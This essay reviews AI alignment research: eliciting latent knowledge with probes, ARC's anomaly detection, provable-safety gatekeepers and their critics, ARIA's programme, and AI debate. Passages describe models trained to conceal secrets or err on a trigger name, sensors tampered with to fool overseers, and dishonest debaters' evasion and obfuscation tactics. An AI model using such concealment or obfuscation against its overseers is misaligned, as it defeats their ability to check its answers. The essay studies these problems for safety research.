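Experimenters had been trying the first of these routes since 2022. In *Discovering latent knowledge in language models without supervision* (2022), Burns, Ye and colleagues looked for a signal of truth in a language model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. Their co-author Jacob Steinhardt had advised Open Philanthropy on the MIRI review.

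Their method takes a yes-or-no question, writes it out once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", and records the activations for each version. It then trains a *probe*, a very simple classifier that turns activations into a probability. Nobody tells the probe which answers are right. Training only pushes it to minimise

(*p*(yes) + *p*(no) − 1)² + min(*p*(yes), *p*(no))².

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for opposite answers. The second is small when the probe is confident. A probe that gives 0.9 and 0.1 scores 0.01, and one that gives 0.5 to both scores 0.25. Across six models and ten sets of questions, the method was about four percentage points more accurate than asking the model. It stayed accurate when the prompt pushed the model towards wrong answers.

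However, what a particular person would say also flips between "yes" and "no", just as truth does. Farquhar and colleagues, in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), added a fictional character's opinion to each prompt and found that the method could learn to report that opinion instead of the truth. The human simulator problem therefore remained even though the method looks inside the model.

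EleutherAI, a non-profit research group that built on this method, helped set up a more direct test. In *Eliciting latent knowledge from quirky language models* (2024), Mallen, Brumley and colleagues trained models on 12 sets of questions to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. They then trained probes on correctly labelled prompts without the name and tested them on prompts with it. They measured success by how often a method ranked a true statement above a false one. The best probe recovered 89% of the performance lost when "Bob" appeared, and 75% when the questions were also harder than those used to train it.

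The drop from 89% to 75% is the figure most relevant to ELK, because ELK is about questions too hard for people to label. The result is fairly encouraging for ordinary cases. But the researchers introduced the errors themselves, and the models still represented the right answers in a form that a simple probe could find. ARC's breaker can suppose that a more alien AI would not represent them that way.

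More recent work has moved from simple probes to methods that can draw out a wider range of information. In *Eliciting secret knowledge from language models*, Conmy, Cywiński and Marks (2025) trained models to conceal a secret word, a secret instruction or the user's gender while still acting on it. A second AI then used various techniques to try to guess the secret. In most of these settings, the best technique was to write the beginning of the model's reply and let the model finish it, which often revealed the secret without any examination of the model's internals. This is useful to an auditor, but there is little reason to expect it to work on a model that has learned to guard against it.

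Karvonen, Chua and colleagues came closer to ARC's reporter in *Activation Oracles* (2025). They trained a language model to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary English. On four test tasks it did at least as well as earlier methods that read a model's internals, and on three it was the best method of any kind. It also generalised better than a pessimist might have expected, recovering information that fine-tuning had put into a model even though its training had included no fine-tuned models. But the researchers knew the answers to its training questions, so the results don't settle ARC's question of how such a reporter would answer when nobody can check.

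*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) makes the quality of supervision an explicit input. The model learns how answers vary with the quality of its evaluator, and in use it is asked to answer for an ideal evaluator. The hope is that it will extend the pattern beyond the evaluators used in training. The reasoning of the 2026 theorem implies that good scores on real evaluators cannot guarantee this, so the method depends on training being biased towards models that extend the pattern correctly.

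### ARC's move to heuristic arguments

ARC had changed direction long before the theorem appeared. In ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, from November 2022, Christiano described a new approach he had developed with Mark Xu. ARC would explain why the predictor normally expects the camera to show the diamond, then check whether the same explanation holds for a new plan, rather than translate everything the predictor knows about the diamond. If the camera will show a diamond because someone has tampered with the camera, the usual explanation should fail even if nobody can say what has happened.

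This requires an explanation that a computer can use. ARC hoped to supply one with *heuristic arguments*, which estimate how a network behaves from its structure and from reasonable assumptions, without a full proof. *Heuristic Arguments*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes the intended procedure, which would find a heuristic argument for why a model does well on trusted data, pick out the internal features the argument relies on, and flag inputs for which those features take unusual values.

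Since 2025 ARC has concentrated on the narrower goal of estimating a network's average output at least as accurately as running it on random inputs would. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) illustrates why this could matter. Suppose a disaster requires three independent failures, each with a chance of one in a million. The combined chance is 10⁻¹⁸, so someone testing random inputs would need roughly 10¹⁸ of them to see the disaster. Someone who knew the structure could estimate the three probabilities separately, using about three million inputs in total, and multiply them.

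ARC calls its general conjecture the matching sampling principle. Given a suitable explanation of the network, and time for about 1/ε² runs of it, an algorithm should achieve

(estimate − true average)² ≤ ε² × variance of the output.

This is the error expected from 1/ε² random runs, so ε = 0.1 corresponds to 100 runs. The full version averages over many randomly chosen questions about the network to stop the explanation from simply containing the answer.

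The algorithm must also be "mechanistic", a term ARC has not defined precisely. Suppose a network has about a million possible inputs, a rough argument puts its average output at 0, and it outputs 1 on all hundred inputs tested. Sampling suggests an average of 1. A mechanistic estimator would give about 0.0001, because it changes the estimate only for the hundred tested inputs unless there is a reason to think the others are similar. That would be far too low if the network always outputs 1, but ARC expects that a short explanation would then exist and that the estimator could use it. The requirement is meant for models that behave well in every test and badly elsewhere, as in the 2026 theorem.

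ARC has made real progress, but its results so far are still far from ELK. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), whose author speaks only for himself, reports an algorithm that beats sampling for simple networks, on average over random weights. Trained networks are harder because training gives them structure, and ARC does not yet fully understand even one non-trivial example of using this structure to improve an estimate. The author says continued failure here would be "a huge red flag". Mechanistic anomaly detection, the part of the programme closest to ELK, is "mostly on the back burner", and nobody has managed to state it as a well-defined mathematical conjecture.

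*My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025) judged ELK sensible as philosophy but hard to turn into experiments on existing models. ARC's new goal is much easier to test, since anyone can check whether an algorithm beats sampling, and ARC has launched a public contest to improve its algorithms for random networks. But even an algorithm that wins outright might still be far from detecting a lie.

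Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in August 2026 and published new odds in *Returning to ARC*. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. Those goals include finding explanations of trained models automatically and efficiently, and using them to answer questions that cannot be answered by sampling. He thinks good explanations very likely exist, but gives less than even odds that finding them will be practical.

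He estimates that ARC's work over the next few years would cut the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of per cent in relative terms, for example from 20% to 19.6%. This estimate covers both the chance of success and how much success would help, which no figure from 2021 did. The 50% given in 2021 was only about whether a solution exists, so the two are not comparable.

### The early expectations in 2026

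Christiano's 50% estimate remains untested, because nobody has published a worst-case solution to ELK and the 2026 theorem excludes only methods that ARC already expected to fail. His estimate of a 25% chance of major progress within a year is easier to judge. ARC had a new approach eleven months later, but its researchers still cannot state the central idea precisely, so it is hard to count this as the progress he had in mind.

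Critics who thought the worst-case standard was too strict can point to the experiments, in which fairly simple tools recovered much of the models' latent knowledge. The experiments so far have not tested Soares's worry about an AI whose abilities and concepts suddenly outgrow its training, because they all used secrets or answers that the researchers could check.

Yudkowsky gave Christiano's schemes no chance of working in time. Christiano now thinks his own programme will probably fall short of its main goals in time, but he considers a 10% chance well worth pursuing. One reason is that he sees a 20–30% chance that existing safety methods will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. He also thinks that if ARC's technical bet is going to fail, ARC has a significant chance of finding out by August 2027.

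## Provable safety: the promised guarantees and the engineers' objections

ARC hopes to predict how a network will behave without a full proof. Proponents of provable safety want that proof, or at least a proven limit on the harm an AI can do, before anyone deploys it. They argue that testing can reveal faults but cannot show that none are left, and that a very capable adversary would look for the ones testers missed.

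### A world that runs on proofs

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Steve Omohundro, of the organisation Beneficial AI Research, made this case most boldly in *Provably safe systems* (2023). They rely on the fact that no system, however intelligent, can find a valid proof of something false, and that checking a proof is much easier than finding one. A checker for Metamath, a computer language for mathematical proofs, takes only about 300 lines of code, so a person can understand all of it. People could therefore let an untrusted AI write a program and a proof that the program obeys certain rules, and run the program only if the checker accepts the proof.

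Tegmark and Omohundro want to extend this from programs to machines. Computer chips would run only code that came with a proof, and secure hardware would block dangerous physical actions unless a proof was provided. Their example is a terrorist group that uses AI to design a virus, has a laboratory make the DNA and spreads the virus with drones. Under their plan, the design AI would produce only designs that were provably safe for humans, and neither the DNA synthesis machine nor the drones would work without a proof of safety.

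The plan's proponents thought AI would soon be able to write the proofs. A system from OpenAI had proved 56.5% of Metamath theorems in 2020, and one from Meta had proved 82.6% in 2022. They expected further gains from splitting long proofs into parts. A proof that takes 40 yes-or-no choices has about a trillion candidates, but two halves of 20 choices each have about two million in total. They wrote that AI did not yet have all the abilities the plan needed, but that "trends suggest that it soon will". They answered anyone who thought it would take decades by saying that most AI researchers had recently expected to wait decades for what GPT-4 could already do. They gave no year and no probability of success.

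Proponents also argued that only provable safety would work. By Gödel's completeness theorem, if a statement holds in every situation that fits a formal description, it has a proof from that description. So if no proof exists that a system is safe, the system must be unsafe in some situation that fits the description, and a hostile AI may find it. This is a good argument about a computer program, which people can describe completely, but it shows much less about a machine that acts on living cells. If the description leaves out how cells work, there may be no proof of safety even though the machine is safe.

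In a talk called *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark gave what he called a toy example of how the method could work. He and Ziming Liu trained a neural network to add binary numbers, and an automated tool turned what it had learned into Python code. They then proved that the code adds all numbers correctly, including those that never appeared in training. Tegmark thought this showed that the wider plan was "not impossible". He also proposed a law against AGI without quantitative safety bounds, comparing it to the rule that companies cannot sell a drug without knowing how often it causes side effects.

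Addition is easy to specify, because everyone agrees on the right answer and the rule fits on one line. Tegmark and Omohundro knew that a rule such as "don't harm humans" was much harder to write. They suggested starting with rules that are easy to state, such as requiring valid credentials to log in to a computer.

### Guaranteed Safe AI and its levels

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a more careful paper, followed in May 2024. David Dalrymple, who works at a British research agency, was one of its two lead authors, and Tegmark and Omohundro were among the other 15. Dalrymple and his co-authors define a family of methods by three components and rank the options for each, from no assurance to the most they can imagine.

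| Component | Lowest level | An intermediate level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 0: none, so the assumptions stay hidden in the training data | 3: models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited | 5: none needed, because the guarantee covers every possible world |
| Safety specification | 0: none | 3: hand-written rules for a few limited properties | 7: everything people might want, in every context |
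| Verifier | 0: no quantitative guarantee | 6: automated tests that would cover every input if they ran forever | 10: a proven bound, with a proof short enough for people to read |

A strong guarantee needs a verifier at level 8 or above. At level 8, the developers know how much of the space of possibilities their tests have not yet covered. At level 9, they have a proven upper limit on the probability of failure, a limit that may be zero. These guarantees are relative to the world model. Under the definition, that model should cover every future effect of the AI that matters to the specification and, where possible, err on the side of caution.

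Dalrymple and his co-authors give a simple formula for what happens when the model may be wrong. Suppose the chance that it is wrong is at most ε at each step, and someone has proved that the AI is safe for *n* steps if the model is right. The AI will then be safe in the real world with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If ε is one in a thousand, the guarantee falls to about 37% after 1,000 steps, even if the proof is perfect. Keeping it at 99.9% over the same number of steps requires an ε of about one in a million. The quality of the final guarantee therefore depends mostly on how well people know their model's error, which they have to learn from evidence.

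The 2024 paper contains no estimate of how likely the whole approach is to work. Its authors say that a system for proving theorems automatically may be feasible "in the coming years", but they call the world model, the specification and large-scale verification difficult problems. They recommend the approach as part of a portfolio that includes testing, and think that partial successes such as verified sensors or remote off switches would be useful even if the most ambitious versions fail.

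### Dickson's argument, premise by premise

In August 2024 Andrew Dickson published a long critique of both papers. He did not object to proofs about software, but he thought they would not provide strong guarantees against the AI threats people worry about most, at least in the near term.

Dickson first argues that a proof is about symbols, which may not match the world. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. This established that the program would not fail because of bugs in its own code, but it did not rule out a defective transistor or guarantee a successful landing. Dickson cites figures that about half of all Mars missions have failed and that software accounts for about a fifth of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would have cut the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

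Omohundro replied that every branch of engineering already copes with a complicated world with simplified models and design rules. Chip designers, for example, follow rules that give them strong assurance that a chip will work. This is true, but engineers also rely on safety margins, testing and experience of past failures. In the 2024 paper's own example, about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later reduced the rate to under 0.4% per decade. This strongly supports modelling what one builds, but the improvement did not come from proving that bridges cannot fall down.

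Dickson's second premise is that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of rules that a computer could use to derive what will happen. Omohundro replied that fundamental physics does have a complete set of rules for everything in ordinary human experience. One reader offered to bet against this at "pretty high odds", expecting that some common experience would turn out to depend on physics nobody yet understands. Another defended Omohundro on the physics but probably agreed with the critics about formal verification.

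That combination is reasonable, because we can know the laws of physics without being able to calculate with them. In 2022 researchers in Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of a specially simplified cell of two billion atoms, which Dickson describes as about the limit of what was possible. A human body has roughly 36 trillion cells, and the effects of a virus can take years to appear.

The proponents' better reply is that a model can be safe without being exact. It can list everything a person might do, for instance, rather than predict what they will do, and the verifier can then check that the AI is safe in each case. But a very cautious model will rule out many harmless actions because it cannot distinguish them from harmful ones.

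Third, Dickson argues that even a perfect set of rules would need accurate data about the starting conditions. When scientists at Google mapped a fragment of human brain in 2024, about a millionth of the whole, the data took up 1.4 petabytes. At that rate, a complete brain would take up 1.4 billion terabytes. Dalrymple and his co-authors had raised this problem themselves. They noted that whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physics, and that people would have to infer such facts from data and allow cautiously for error. Dickson complains that they put this in a footnote and offered no solution. They did suggest a direction, but he is right that it falls well short of a method.

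He also thought that AI would probably help with proving theorems, but he saw little sign that it would soon supply the models and the data, and an AI capable of doing so might arrive too late to be useful. He added that a proof guarantees nothing about a physical machine unless that machine matches the one described in the proof, with the same circuits and no hidden back door. Tegmark and Omohundro were aware of this problem, and they list tamper detection and easily inspected hardware among the research challenges they invite others to take up.

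The 2024 paper also gives a general answer to doubts about world models. It argues that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated dangerous plans, the world must be predictable enough for people to build accurate models of it. This underestimates the defender's task, because a guarantee has to cover every plan an attacker might try, while the attacker needs to understand the world only well enough to make one plan work and can adjust that plan along the way.

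The proponents' other, stronger answer is that every way of making AI safe rests on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit, so a regulator can challenge them.

### Hatfield-Dodds on weights and tools

Zac Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a tool that about a million software developers use to test programs with many random inputs. Dalrymple and his co-authors thanked him for feedback on their paper. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, speaking only for himself, he said that he liked formal verification and wanted it in the portfolio of approaches, but that many papers claimed too much for it.

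One of his objections is that nobody can prove much about a large neural network. Even a small language model contains a few billion numbers, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. The tools also can't treat those numbers as exact, because computers round them and the rounding sometimes causes errors.

Omohundro largely accepted this. Early in 2025, commenting on a response to critics by Nora Ammann, his co-author on the 2024 paper, he agreed that proofs about the inside of today's language models were unlikely to be practical. He proposed putting a *gatekeeper* between the AI and the world instead. The AI's internal computation is unrestricted, but it must submit each proposed action with a proof that the action meets the specification, and the gatekeeper blocks any action that lacks a valid proof. This answers the objection about weights, but safety then depends entirely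 on the specification and the world model, where the other objections apply.

Hatfield-Dodds thinks a world model only shifts the problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather people spent the time asking directly what could go wrong and why. The two approaches may be closer than they sound, since a good list of what could go wrong is itself a rough world model. But a rough model justifies only a rough estimate, and he objects to papers that promise more.

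He also doubts that people can avoid the danger by using AI only as a tool for writing verified software. Ordinary software will not match machine learning at what machine learning does best, so companies will keep deploying neural networks. Someone can also turn a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and carrying out the answer. Omohundro replied that this is why the world needs gatekeepers.

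But a gatekeeper protects only the equipment that has one. When another reader pointed out that a hostile AI could secretly build its own equipment, Omohundro called the problem "potentially huge". His designs for a safe world require every AI to run on a single proven infrastructure, and he thought the period before that would be the most dangerous. The guarantee therefore depends on the politics of getting the whole world to adopt that infrastructure.

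### One machine, two proofs

The dispute is easiest to judge in the case that both sides discuss, a machine that makes DNA to order. There are at least two things one might try to prove about it. Write *s* for the sequence a customer orders and *L* for a list of approved sequences. The modest claim is that, for every possible order,

the machine makes *s* only if *s* is in *L*.

The ambitious claim is that, for every sequence the machine is willing to make,

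Pr(serious harm, given *s*) ≤ δ,

where δ is some very small number that society has agreed to accept.

| What someone must do | "It makes only approved sequences" | "It makes nothing harmful" |
|---|---|---|
| State the rule | Compare the order with a list | Define harm and choose δ |
| Show that the software follows the rule | Feasible with effort | The same, once the rule exists as a program |
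| Show that the hardware obeys the software | Needs a model of the machine and of possible tampering | The same |
| Show that following the rule keeps people safe | Outside the proof, because experts judge each sequence | Needs a model of what any sequence could do to people |

Nobody has the model listed last in the table. It would have to predict which molecules a DNA sequence leads to, what they do in a cell, how they affect the body and whether the effect spreads to other people. It would also have to cover sequences that no laboratory has made. There are about a billion billion possible sequences of 30 letters, and a virus has thousands of letters. Hatfield-Dodds thought a proof that DNA is safe for humans would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology", since biologists do not know what much of the genetic material already inside people does.

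Omohundro answered that he and Tegmark had never proposed a machine that decides for itself which DNA is safe. A biosafety board would draw up a list of safe DNA, and the proof would only have to show that no AI could get the machine to make anything else. This proposal is sensible and much easier to achieve. The 2024 paper also lists synthesisers that provably cannot make "certain pathogens" among the easier goals, and a commenter on Dickson's critique accused him of ignoring such narrower goals.

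The ambitious version that critics attack comes from the proponents' own papers. The 2023 paper refers to designs that are "provably safe for humans". Another example in the 2024 paper, on which Omohundro is a core author, describes an AI that verifies, for any given sequence, that the risk of harmful uses stays below a set bound. The world model for this example is "the relationship between molecular structures and pathology", which nobody can simply look up.

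The two claims are connected. An engineer could try to prove the ambitious one with a cautious model, which treats a sequence as dangerous unless there is good evidence that it is not. The machine would then refuse nearly everything except sequences that experts have already studied, so in practice it would work from an approved list. A list of forbidden sequences would burden researchers less, but its failures would be more dangerous, because the machine would make any dangerous sequence the experts had not thought of.

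An approved list also has limits, because the board can make mistakes and has to consider whether pieces that are harmless separately become dangerous when joined. The proof guarantees only that the machine follows the board's decisions. Such a machine would still be a considerable improvement on those Omohundro described in 2025, which he said let anybody make anything.

The same difficulty can arise without any biology. A programmer who strongly favours proof-carrying code gave the example of a program that exchanges normal messages with a database on the internet and triggers a bug that nobody knows about. One can prove that the program does what its author intended, but proving that it harms nothing else would require a description of every system it might ever contact. So it is often possible to prove that a system follows a stated rule, but usually impossible to prove that following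 the rule has no bad consequences.

### Bounds instead of certainty

Another reader thought Dickson was wrong to treat the programme as a promise of zero failures. Dalrymple's approach requires only a known limit on the probability of failure, and a specification may itself allow some risk. The correction is fair for the 2024 paper, but Tegmark and Omohundro had mostly written as if the proofs would make harm impossible, though they listed proofs of probability bounds as a research topic.

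Dickson answered that a weak bound would be of little interest, because a machine that makes a dangerous pathogen 1% of the time is not safe, particularly if somebody is trying to misuse it. He also suspected that a guarantee with only 50% confidence would take nearly as much modelling as one close to 100%. Misuse is a problem even with a much stronger bound. A proof that any accepted sequence has at most a one-in-a-million chance of being dangerous would reassure one honest customer. But if the true chance is at that limit, an attacker who gets a million different sequences accepted has about a 63% chance of obtaining at least one dangerous one, assuming the errors are independent.

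A bound can deal with this if it covers everything an attacker might do and is small enough. Dickson's argument does not show that such bounds are impossible. But somebody has to justify the number, and there is no model from which to derive it for the effects of unfamiliar DNA. A bound estimated by experts may be very useful, but it is not the kind of guarantee that set this programme apart from ordinary risk assessment.

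In *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025), Panigrahy and Sharan argue from logic that no AI can be accurate, trusted and human-level at once. An AI is accurate if it never makes a false claim, trusted if people assume that it is accurate, and human-level if it can solve every problem that a person can. The reasoning is close to Alan Turing's proof that no program can always tell whether other programs will stop. It uses a program that asks the AI whether the program itself will ever stop. If the AI answers, the program does the opposite of what the AI predicted, and if the AI declines to answer, the program runs forever. An accurate AI has to decline, because either answer would be false. A person who trusts the AI can work this out and conclude that the program never stops, which the AI cannot say without being wrong, so the AI is not human-level.

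This does little to weaken the case for provable safety, because a gatekeeper does not have to settle every question and can refuse anything that lacks a proof. Omohundro had already made a similar point about Turing's result, arguing that engineers need to verify only the systems they have designed for the purpose, not every possible program.

### The forecast for 2026

In his first reply to Dickson, Omohundro wrote that several experts predicted AI systems based on language models would reach "human PhD level at theorem proving by 2026". He endorsed that date and predicted that this would "open the floodgates" for safety applications, among others.

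The experts seem to have been right about theorem proving. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, many with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. OpenAI chose what to publish, and it warned that the results without Lean proofs might contain errors. Anyone can run the checker on the Lean proofs instead of trusting OpenAI about the reasoning, but readers still have to confirm that the statement proved in Lean is the one the manuscript claims to prove.

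So far there is no public sign of a DNA synthesiser or a drone that will not work without a proof of safety, and the best-funded attempt to build such guarantees was still developing its tools in mid-2026. This is roughly what one would expect from Dickson's argument. AI has become very good at the verifier's job, as he had agreed it probably would, but the world model and the specification still depend on knowledge of things outside mathematics.

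It is too early to say Omohundro was wrong about the consequences. He gave no date for them, and AI of this quality has had little time to change how companies build software or hardware. The first real test will be in software, where the rules are easier to state and a proof can cover most of what matters. If verified programs remain rare even though proofs have become easy to produce, his explanation of why people seldom use formal methods will look much weaker.

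### ARIA's Safeguarded AI

The best-funded attempt at provable safety is Safeguarded AI, which Dalrymple set up and directed at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). According to t3n's *„Nicht in den Abgrund hineinfahren“*, a German report from August 2024, the programme was to receive £59 million over four years, and Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner and co-author of the 2024 paper, joined as scientific director. The plan was to build a gatekeeper AI that would use scientific world models and mathematical proofs to check whether other AI systems were safe in areas such as transport and energy. At the time, gatekeepers were purely hypothetical, and formal verification worked only for fairly small systems.

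The programme had separate parts for mathematical tools, the AI that would use them, and applications. In *Safeguarded AI*, a later version of the programme's thesis, Ammann recalls that the original aim was to demonstrate real economic benefits from frontier AI in business and in safety-critical areas. This was a good aim for a programme with so many sceptics, because a working system in a power grid would have been a better answer to them than another paper.

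Work on the applications began in spring 2025, when nine teams received funding. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) describes two of the teams. One aimed to provide guarantees for AI that runs business processes. The other wanted to use AI to coordinate millions of electric cars, heat pumps and batteries on the British grid. Its leader, Thomas Morstyn, said that grid operators had not adopted this kind of AI because nobody had a rigorous way to make it safe. Both projects are much narrower than preventing an AI takeover, and a battery's behaviour is far easier to model than a virus's.

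In November 2025 ARIA changed the focus of its Safeguarded AI programme because general AI systems had improved faster than expected, according to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview with Dalrymple. ARIA would no longer invest in specialised AI to use its mathematical tools and would instead make the tools broader and more powerful. It also cancelled the part of the programme that was to develop a general-purpose workflow for safeguarded AI, according to its *Safeguarded AI* funding page.

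ARIA said that its conviction in the programme's vision had not changed. Its reason for changing the plan is plausible, since there is little point in paying for a specialised system if the next commercial model will do the job better. But this is the programme's own account, not an outside review like the one Open Philanthropy commissioned on MIRI. ARIA also dropped the part that came closest to testing whether the whole idea works, which would have combined an AI, a world model and a verifier in one system.

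Dalrymple himself had become pessimistic about timing. In a January 2026 interview with *The Guardian*, quoted in Mint's *‘We will be outcompeted’*, he said that people cannot assume advanced AI systems are reliable. He doubted that the science needed to ensure their reliability would arrive soon enough, given commercial pressure, and thought people should concentrate on limiting the damage instead. He expected AI to be able to do a full day's research and development work by late 2026, which would speed up progress further. His view of what was possible in the near term was by then close to Dickson's, though he blamed the pace of AI development more than the difficulty of modelling the world.

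He has since become a technical adviser to the programme, and Ammann has taken over as its director. By June 2026, the page for ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme listed its two priorities as a broader set of tools for mathematical assurance and a demonstration of their value in cybersecurity. This is narrower than ARIA's original ambition, but cybersecurity is a better choice for a first demonstration because much of it concerns whether a program follows a stated rule, and even Dickson expects proofs to be useful for that.

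## Debate and the obfuscated arguments problem

Unlike provable safety, debate is meant for questions that have no complete proof for a computer to check. It relies on a rival AI to find mistakes in an argument, so a person has to check only a small part of it.

### One line of argument

Irving and colleagues describe a zero-sum game between two copies of the same AI. Both copies see a question and state their answers, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the copy that gave the most true, useful information. Training rewards each copy for winning. After training, people can skip the debate and just ask for the answer, since the AI should have learned to give answers it could defend.

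Suppose a judge asks where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which is warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an express service takes only two weeks. If Alice has no reply, Bob wins. She can't switch to Hawaii, because that would concede that Bali beats Alaska.

The judge hears one chain of objections and never learns about the beaches or the hotels. One chain is enough if both players are strong, because Alice attacked what she thought was the weakest point in Bob's case. If that point holds, the rest probably does too. Similarly, a beginner can tell which of two Go experts is better from the final score, without understanding the moves.

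### The 2018 theorem

Counting prime numbers shows how far this could go. As a small example, suppose the question is how many primes there are up to 20. There are eight, but Alice claims nine. She has to split her total, so she says there are five up to 10 and four from 11 to 20. Bob knows there are only four up to 10, so he challenges the first count. Alice splits the five into three up to 5 and two from 6 to 10, and Bob challenges the second count. Two rounds later, Alice has to claim that a particular number, such as 9, is prime, and the judge can see that it isn't.

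For a range of a trillion numbers, the same method needs only about 40 rounds. The judge checks that each pair of numbers adds up and tests a single number at the end.

The theorem replaces the human judge with a program *H* that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question *q*. If both players play perfectly, Alice wins when

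there is an *x*₁ such that for every *x*₂ there is an *x*₃ … such that *H*(*q*, *x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃, …) = 1,

where Alice chooses the odd-numbered statements and Bob the even-numbered ones. Computer scientists already knew that every question in the class PSPACE can take this form. PSPACE contains every yes-or-no question that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. So a judge who can check only short arguments could get correct answers to questions that it could never work through alone.

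Irving and colleagues called this an analogy and gave no odds that debate would work with people. They listed ten reasons to worry, including that a judge might cling to a false belief or fail to follow arguments about unfamiliar concepts, and that training might never settle on honest play. They thought an honest admission of ignorance would do no harm, but that successful lies "could be disastrous". In OpenAI's announcement, they claimed only that debate or something similar "could eventually help" to train AI for tasks beyond human ability. An 80,000 Hours interview with Christiano (2018) also includes the caution that honesty might not be the best strategy in a debate.

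Early results for debate were encouraging. In one experiment, two players took turns revealing pixels of a handwritten digit to a weak image classifier, one arguing for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. The classifier was right 59.4% of the time with six random pixels and 88.9% of the time with six pixels that the players chose. People who informally played a similar game with photographs of cats and dogs found it extremely difficult to lie. But in both games the players could see the whole picture, so the honest player always had the facts needed to expose a lie.

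### Debates between people

In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe a harder test. In the second half of 2019, their team at OpenAI, which included Irving, ran debates in ordinary language. The debaters, who stood in for advanced AIs, knew a lot of physics, and the judges knew little. One debater honestly defended the right answer, while the other could be as devious as they liked in defending a worse one. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time, after at most ten minutes.

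The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky problems that need little mathematics. One problem is to work out what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts (it stays the same). The team had trouble with a question about a slinky, a spring toy, because videos showed the answer but none of the debaters could easily explain it.

The first debates were exchanges of free text, and they went badly. Online workers who judged the transcripts tended to rush. The team then recruited smart, motivated judges who could question the debaters, but the debates still did not work reliably, even when a judge spent about an hour on one. Honest debaters could not get clear answers from their opponents. When one asked what would happen if the density of the ice varied, the opponent pretended not to understand and asked a different question.

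The team responded to each failure by adding a rule. These are the main rules it added up to December 2020, when Barnes and Christiano published an update.

| What the dishonest debater did | The new rule |
|---|---|
| Dodged questions and steered away from weak points | Debaters make a few short claims and objections, and the next round covers only one disputed claim |
| Made true claims that were misleading together | The opponent can dispute whether the claims support the answer |
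| Changed the meaning of a vague phrase | The opponent can cross-examine an earlier copy of the debater |
| Kept returning to the same question to prolong the debate | Choosing the next topic costs a debater part of their score |
| Claimed to be surer than the evidence allowed | The score depends on the accuracy of each debater's probabilities |

Barnes told AXRP that she was most pleased with cross-examination. One dishonest debater had argued that when air escapes from a floating iceberg, the iceberg displaces more water, so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, it does displace more water, but the total displaced stays the same and nothing spills. If it includes the air, displacing more water would cause a spill, but the amount displaced doesn't increase. The debater switched between these meanings to defend whichever step was under attack.

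An AI debater would find it harder than a human to change the meaning of a claim during a debate, because people can save a copy of the AI when it makes the claim and later ask the copy what it meant. The copy doesn't know which step is under attack, so it has to settle on one meaning or risk contradicting itself. With human debaters, a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate could answer instead. In theory, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes questions whose proofs may be exponentially long.

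Charging debaters to choose the topic also makes use of what they know. An honest debater who knows where the mistake is can pay several times to steer towards it, then win and recover the cost, while a dishonest debater who attacks a sound argument keeps paying without finding a mistake.

The scoring rule deals with a subtler kind of dishonesty. Suppose the honest debater correctly says that a claim is 98% likely to be true and the dishonest one says 99.99%. If whoever gave the truth the higher probability wins, the dishonest debater wins 98 times in 100. Under a logarithmic rule, the dishonest debater gains about 0.02 points on the honest one each of those 98 times but loses about 5.3 points each of the other two, and comes out behind.

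In August 2020 Barnes published *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol*, which invited outsiders to attack the rules. She planned to start with a few people. If they found no fault in the debate mechanism itself, she would bring in more or offer prizes for dishonest wins. The team also offered $30 an hour to people willing to train as honest debaters. By then it accepted only judges who answered all five questions on a reasoning test correctly but got at least one easy physics question wrong.

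### A flaw that neither side can find

These rules did little against an argument that confused both debaters. Barnes had come across one in 2019 while playing both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. She was confident that, without friction, the distances had to be equal, because any difference would make a perpetual motion machine possible. But she could also argue that one jet went further, using Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure. She could not find the mistake in that second argument.

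Some made-up numbers show the difficulty. Suppose a dishonest debater gives an argument with 100 steps, all of which have to hold, and each step looks 99% likely to be sound. If the steps are independent, the chance that they all hold is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

The honest debater can therefore say that the argument probably fails, but not where. A judge who checks one random step has a 99% chance of finding no error. That result should barely change the judge's mind, because the chance that the other 99 steps all hold is still only about 37%.

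The honest debater may even know of a separate proof that the conclusion is false. At least one of the 100 steps must then be wrong, but each can still look 99% sound on its own because the flaw could be in any of them.

Splitting the argument in half, as Bob did with the primes, no longer helps. An honest debater who knew where the flaw was could reach it in seven rounds. Having to guess at every split leaves them about a 1% chance of reaching it, and the rule meant to wear down dishonest debaters penalises them for each guess.

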